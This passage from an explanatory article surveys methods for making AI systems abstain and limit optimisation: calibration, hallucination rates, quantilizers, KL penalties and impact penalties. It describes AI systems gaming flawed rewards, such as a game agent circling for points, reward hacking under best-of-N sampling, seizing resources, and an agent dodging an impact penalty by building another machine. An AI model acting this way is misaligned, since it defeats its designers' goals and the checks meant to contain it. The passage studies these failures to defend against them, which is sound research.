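Rabanser and Papernot found that stronger image classifiers came closer to the ideal curve. They saw the same pattern in two sizes of Google's language model Gemma 3, using the probability of the first word of the answer as the confidence score. The gap below is an average over all levels of coverage:

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.2% | 11.4 points |
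| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | ARC-Challenge (science) | 68.9% | 9.1 points |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.6% | 10.7 points |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.5% | 8.2 points |

The type of question mattered more than the size of the model. For the smaller model on MMLU, the average gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 points on the "noisiest". Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to noise, but they sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on the answers, so the noisiest quarter may also include questions that are clear but hard.

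Distribution shift also widened the gap, so abstention worked worst on unfamiliar cases, where a user needs it most. The selective classifiers moved further from the ideal curve and were more often wrong with high confidence as photographs became more blurred or otherwise damaged. The same happened when a cancer detector was tested on tissue images from a different hospital.

### Calibration and ranking

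A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, for example, 70% should be correct. To measure this, researchers usually group answers by confidence and average the difference between confidence and accuracy over the groups. If 600 answers have an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%, and another 400 have 60% and 55%, the *expected calibration error* is

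0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points

A well-calibrated model can still be poor at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be correct. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to decide which answers to withhold.

Many calibration methods correct the confidence scores after training without changing their order. If such a method lowers three scores from 99%, 95% and 90% to 80%, 70% and 60%, the third answer is still the first to drop, so accuracy at each level of coverage stays the same. Some methods make the ranking worse by replacing all the scores in a range with one value, because the system then has to choose at random which of those cases to drop.

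The most common method, *temperature scaling*, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. When there are more than two possible answers, this can slightly change how cases rank by confidence. Suppose a model is 73% confident in one case, where a single alternative has the remaining probability, and 79% confident in another, where two alternatives share the remainder equally. Dividing the raw scores by 4 changes these figures to 56% and 45%, which reverses their order.

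In the experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged, both for image classifiers and for the smaller Gemma model. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order of the cases, but developers have to train and run all five.

Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small second network to predict the image classifier's mistakes from its internal features. It did little better than the classifier's confidence on CIFAR-10, an easy set of photographs, but much better on harder sets, with or without temperature scaling. The features therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the confidence scores did not reflect. Only the five-network average consistently left little room for improvement.

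Calibration still helps developers set the threshold. If a wrong answer costs 100 dollars and a person's review costs 5, the system should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. If answers it rates as 95% likely to be right are right only 80% of the time, each loses 20 dollars on average instead of 5. Developers can avoid relying on the stated probabilities by choosing a threshold that keeps the average loss on held-out cases below a target, as conformal risk control does. They still need confidence scores that are generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because otherwise the threshold that meets the target will leave most cases unanswered.

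### How often leading models guess

A language model can also abstain by saying that it does not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

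It is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right. The results from autumn 2026 differ greatly. The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
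| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra guessed often, although it answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. Knowing more facts evidently does not make a model better at declining questions it cannot answer. Earlier in the year, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall in the guessing rate of OpenAI's models, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Those tests used an older set of questions, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% does not necessarily mean that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

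A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0%, so Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had 68% right and a net score of 46, which implies that 22% were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply the figures in the second row (rounded):

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
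|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer cancels half the benefit of a right one, the two models are about equal. If it cancels the benefit of ten right ones, Fable does more harm than good, while Carbon still does slightly more good than harm. Fable is therefore the better choice for a pub quiz, and Carbon is better for someone who looks up drug doses without checking them.

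Unlike most tests, AA-Omniscience gives models credit for declining to answer. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucinations makes up another 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If a model gets 60% of the questions right, gets 20% wrong and declines the rest, then with these weights, answering one more question would be expected to raise its overall score only if the answer were at least 77% likely to be right.

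### The cost of declining

Every declined case leaves work for somebody else. Suppose an insurer's model handles 1,000 claims, each error costs 100 dollars, and a person's review costs 8 dollars. The insurer could pass on different numbers of the least certain claims:

| Claims passed to a person | Errors left | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
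| 200 | 10 | $1,000 | $1,600 | $2,600 |
| 500 | 2 | $200 | $4,000 | $4,200 |

Passing 200 claims to reviewers costs the least. The most cautious option has the fewest errors but costs 1,600 dollars more. The table also assumes that the reviewers are always right. If they get 5% of the 200 claims wrong, the total cost of the 200-claim option rises to 3,600 dollars.

Organisations can also misuse abstention. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high. A lender, for instance, could make its model artificially unsure about applicants from one district, then refuse to process their applications automatically. Rabanser proposes auditing the model's calibration and using cryptographic proofs that it ran as claimed. An auditor would notice if the applicants the model was "unsure"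 about were as predictable as everyone else.

### When inaction does harm

Abstaining can itself cause harm. A patient with sepsis gets worse while the case waits for a doctor, and a car in a fast lane cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger. Such cases violate the assumption behind conformal risk control that more caution never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without this assumption, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

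Suppose a wrong decision by a hospital's software costs 100 units of harm, waiting for a doctor costs 2, and the target is an average of 1. If the software passes on 30% of patients and decides wrongly for 0.2%, the average harm is

0.3 × 2 + 0.002 × 100 = 0.8

This meets the target. But the most cautious setting, in which every patient waits, has an average harm of 2 and does not.

For losses that only occasionally rise with caution, Angelopoulos and colleagues propose replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This fails for the hospital, because every setting then has a loss of at least 2 and none can qualify. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) makes conformal risk control more efficient but still assumes that the most cautious action always meets the target.

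*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one test case hardly changes the loss at the chosen setting. A loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious is one way to get stability, but not the only one. The hospital might therefore get a guarantee for the moderate setting if it had enough test cases and a stable way to choose among settings. It would also have to measure the harm of waiting, which an ordinary accuracy test leaves out.

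## Limiting how hard a system optimises

Even a system that often abstains usually picks the option with the highest score when it acts. That score comes from a stated goal, which rarely covers everything the designers want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program maximised its score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

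### Why searching harder makes small errors matter

Suppose planning software scores business plans by predicted profit, and the score is accurate for all but one plan in 10,000. The exceptions, such as a plan to bribe an inspector, score higher than any honest plan. If the software picks the highest-scoring of ten plans, it chooses an exception about 0.1% of the time. If it picks from 100,000, it almost always chooses one, even though the scoring has the same small flaw in both cases.

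Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, measured a similar effect with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. As N grew from 1 to 1,024 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose at first but then typically fell, even though the chosen answers' scores kept rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the "hacking threshold".

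A result can be worse than the best possible one without being a disaster. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore compares the outcome of deploying a system with what would happen if nobody deployed it. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than this baseline, but not catastrophically. To measure how bad an outcome is, the paper also considers the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The closer the outcome's value is to that value, the more the system has undone the benefits of past human activity.

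*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model, that a sufficiently capable maximiser causes a catastrophe unless its stated goal contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But it also proves that a system whose goal contains little of this information can improve on the status quo if its capabilities are limited enough.

### Quantilizers

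Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a system that optimises only to a chosen degree (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks them by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to the trusted probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero its choice approaches the highest-scoring action the person might take.

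The quantilizer limits the expected cost of anything the score leaves out. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) the hidden cost, which is never negative. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and scaling it up to 1 makes each kept action at most 1/q times as likely as before. All other actions get a probability of zero. So for every action

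Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the trusted distribution's expected cost. If q = 0.01 and the trusted distribution's expected cost is 0.001, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1. It equals 0.1 if every action in the top 1% costs 0.1 and the rest cost nothing.

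A maximiser has no such limit on expected harm. Suppose one action does a million units of harm and a trusted person takes it once in a billion decisions, which adds 0.001 units to the person's average harm per decision. A maximiser takes the action every time if it has the highest score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in 10 million decisions, which adds at most 0.1 units to its expected harm per decision.

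A smaller q gives higher scores but a weaker guarantee. If the trusted actions' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, in the same units as the cost, the results are:

| q | Average score | Ceiling on expected cost | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 | about 0 |

A q of about 0.045 gives the best guarantee here. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

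The proof fails if the score also leaves out benefits. Suppose half of a doctor's actions do 10 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 10 units of unmeasured harm. The doctor's unmeasured effects average zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only the harmful half. Carey shows that if unmeasured effects can be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee.

### Trusted actions and repeated choices

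Developers can get a trusted distribution from records of human behaviour. Carey ranked recordings of people playing three simple games by a deliberately flawed reward, then trained quantilizers to imitate only the top-ranked ones. In one game, the reward measured how far a simulated hopping robot leaned forward, when the real aim was to travel without falling over. Programs that maximised the flawed rewards did badly at the real aims, and the quantilizers beat them in all three games. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot game, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

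Best-of-N sampling has a similar ceiling and is easier to use with a language model. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its ordinary probability. With 100 samples, the expected hidden harm is therefore at most 100 times the model's usual level, as with q = 0.01, so this limit helps only if the usual level is low enough.

The ceiling applies to one choice. If the harm from each choice is separate, ten choices with a ceiling of 0.1 each have a total ceiling of 1. But harm can also come from a combination of harmless-looking steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and a trusted person takes each with a probability of one in 1,000, independently, and so causes the disaster once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take each action 10% of the time, so it could cause the disaster once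 in 1,000 attempts, a million times as often.

Choosing among whole plans instead of single steps restores the factor of 100, but developers then need a trusted distribution of plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for repeated choices, but it assumes that the harms from those choices are independent.

### The KL penalty

Developers of language models more often limit optimisation with a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to get high rewards. To keep it close to a reference model, usually its own earlier version, they maximise

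average reward − β × KL(P, R)

where P is the new model, R is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P, R) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/R(x))

summed over all answers x. It is zero if the models are identical and infinite if the new model can give an answer that the reference model never would. The unit is the nat. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain that the penalty is meant to keep the model among the kinds of answers for which the reward model is accurate.

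Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when a rare answer becomes much more common. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% increases it by only about 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that probability to at most 0.01%.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this weakness can make the penalty useless when reward errors have a heavy tail, which in their definition means that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the reference model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t² in a heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in a light-tailed one. A new model raises that probability to 10/t, which adds at least 10 to its average reward:

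| Threshold t | New probability | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When rewards have a heavy tail, the model can gain the same reward for almost no penalty by making its rare rewards more extreme. If those extreme rewards are errors, its answers are on average no better than the reference model's.

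The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise average quality without limit. They tested two open reward models on random and chatbot-written texts, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-reward texts did not find a way to gain much reward with little divergence from the original model. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence but only about 0.02 to the average reward.

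Optimisation can still fail when errors have light tails, because the errors may depend on quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that optimising against small reward models eventually made answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues think this dependence is probably why. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimisation can go from useful to useless to harmful as the tail of the error gets heavier relative to the tail of the true goal.

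Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tail problem but can create another. For example, a trading program whose reward stops falling at a loss of 1,000 dollars gets the same reward whether it loses 1,000 dollars or a million.

### Penalising large changes in probability

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking of answers but exaggerates the extremes. They then trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and checked its answers with a stronger reward model.

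With the KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, which penalise large increases in an answer's probability more heavily, they usually rose and levelled off. The most extreme Rényi penalty depends only on the largest ratio of new to old probability, which a quantilizer caps at 1/q. The experiment supports the theory about heavy tails, but it does not show that ordinary reward models have them. The stronger reward model was also only a substitute for human judgement.

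Other recent methods change how a system selects among sampled outputs. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into actions. It spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates out of 75, rather than always taking the top one. The unsteered model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised that by 8–9 percentage points, but spreading the choice very evenly lost most of the gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers whose reward estimates are uncertain.

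### When the reference model only imitates people

A KL penalty can also fail because the reference model imitates the people whom developers trust imperfectly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that an imitator must give some probability to actions people would never take, because it cannot rule them out. If it gives such an action a probability of one in 1,000, a new model can take that action and still have a finite KL divergence from the imitator, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

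The problem is greatest in new situations, where the imitator has the least evidence. Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator, which bases its predictions on every computable explanation of its data, gives noticeable probability to simple behaviour that people have never shown. If describing a switch to that behaviour takes 20 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of roughly one in a million, and the penalty for switching is about 14 nats. After that, the penalty for continuing is almost zero. More training data barely helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep happening.

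To look for this in practice, they trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. With 20 nats, the model used much of its budget early to switch to silence. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, the model made this switch only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat version's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat version's in 89%.

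The experiment supports the claim that training can amplify simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It also suggests that developers should monitor the total KL over a conversation, because empty replies did not become rarer when the conversation was lengthened and the KL budget stayed the same. However, a silent teacher is a poor result but not a catastrophe, and the proofs concern an ideal imitator that nobody can build.

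Replacing KL with another distance may not help. Cohen and colleagues show that a system limited by total variation distance, a common alternative, increases the probability only of reward-maximising actions, which are the ones to avoid. They propose instead an imitator that considers several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. If the models gave an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, it would be forbidden. The imitator would ask a person for help with the remaining probability. This would give a guarantee if the true model were among those considered, but nobody has found a practical way to build it.

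Quantilizers have the same weakness when their trusted distribution comes from a model that imitates people. With q = 0.01, if the model gives a probability of one in 1,000 to an action that people never take, the quantilizer could take that action with a probability of 10%.

### Impact penalties

Impact penalties measure changes to the world instead of how unusual an action is, because a cleaning robot could break a vase while doing something ordinary, or follow an unusual plan without breaking anything.

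*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily an agent can still reach other states of the world. If the quickest route from x to s takes N steps, the reachability of s is

R(x, s) = γ^N

where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and an unreachable state has zero. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states, compared with a baseline state b:

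penalty = average over s of max(0, R(b, s) − R(x, s))

The robot receives a small penalty for moving a chair, because it can move the chair back, and a larger one for breaking a vase, because it can then no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), looks at how well the agent could pursue other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

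adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i after an action. Suppose the agent could achieve 10 on each of two auxiliary goals after doing nothing. Breaking a tool lowers one value to 8, so the penalty is λ × 2/20 = 0.1λ. Seizing more resources raises both values to 15, so the penalty is λ × 10/20 = 0.5λ. AUP discourages collecting power because it penalises gains as well as losses.

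Researchers tested AUP in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that AUP produced careful and effective behaviour even when the auxiliary goals were random. This is encouraging, because designers may not have to list everything that matters to people. AUP variants also compared favourably with a reachability method. But gridworlds have few states and simple actions, so these results are weak evidence about the real world.

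### Choosing the baseline

The effect of an impact penalty depends on what counts as "no impact". If the baseline is the starting state, the robot can lower its penalty by preventing changes that people make, such as eating the food on a table. This problem goes away if the baseline is what would have happened had the robot done nothing from the start, but that baseline can reward undoing good work. Suppose the robot is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. After collecting the reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

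A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back in danger. This baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. In a moving car, for example, doing nothing would mean running off the road, so the baseline would penalise steering.

Impact penalties also discourage large changes that people want, such as curing a disease. If the penalty covers only the agent's own abilities, the agent might avoid it by building a second machine to do the harmful work. Overman and Bayati note that the original version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) requires solving every auxiliary task, gives no principled way to choose the penalty weight λ, and does not guarantee a maximum rate of harmful outcomes.

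Their own method adapts AUP for language-model agents. Several weaker overseers, such as smaller models, score each proposed action and the baseline action. The penalty is the sum of the differences, and λ changes after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the target average loss and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.05 and η = 1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95, and each safe action lowers it by 0.05. It takes 19 safe actions to cancel the effect of one violation.

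Overman and Bayati tested the method on a deliberately misaligned agent repairing software, and on text games that involve ethical choices. Violation rates closely matched the targets. The method's guarantee, unlike that of conformal risk control, does not require exchangeable cases, so it can hold when one action affects the next. But the losses must have a known maximum, somebody must observe them, and enough caution must eventually make the system safe. The guarantee covers the long-run average, so it does not rule out a single irreversible disaster.

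### What each method limits

| Method | What it limits | Main weakness | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Expected hidden cost, relative to trusted actions | Harm from combinations of choices | Its close relative, best-of-N, but not the exact method in the tests above |
| KL penalty | Average distance from a reference model | Rare answers can become much more common | Widely used in RLHF |
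| Impact penalty | Change in what the agent can reach or achieve | Depends on the baseline and the goals measured | An adapted version, on software and text games |

Only the quantilizer directly limits expected harm, and it requires a trusted distribution whose expected harm is known. If most of that harm comes from rare disasters, developers may not be able to measure it. A KL penalty is easier to use because developers can estimate the KL distance using samples, but a small distance does not imply little harm. An impact penalty can discourage damage that no reward model accounts for, if the damage changes something the penalty measures.

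None of these methods limits the harm a single action can do. The quantilizer in the earlier example could still take the million-unit action once in 10 million decisions. Ruling out that action requires either a trusted distribution that gives it zero probability or a check that blocks it.
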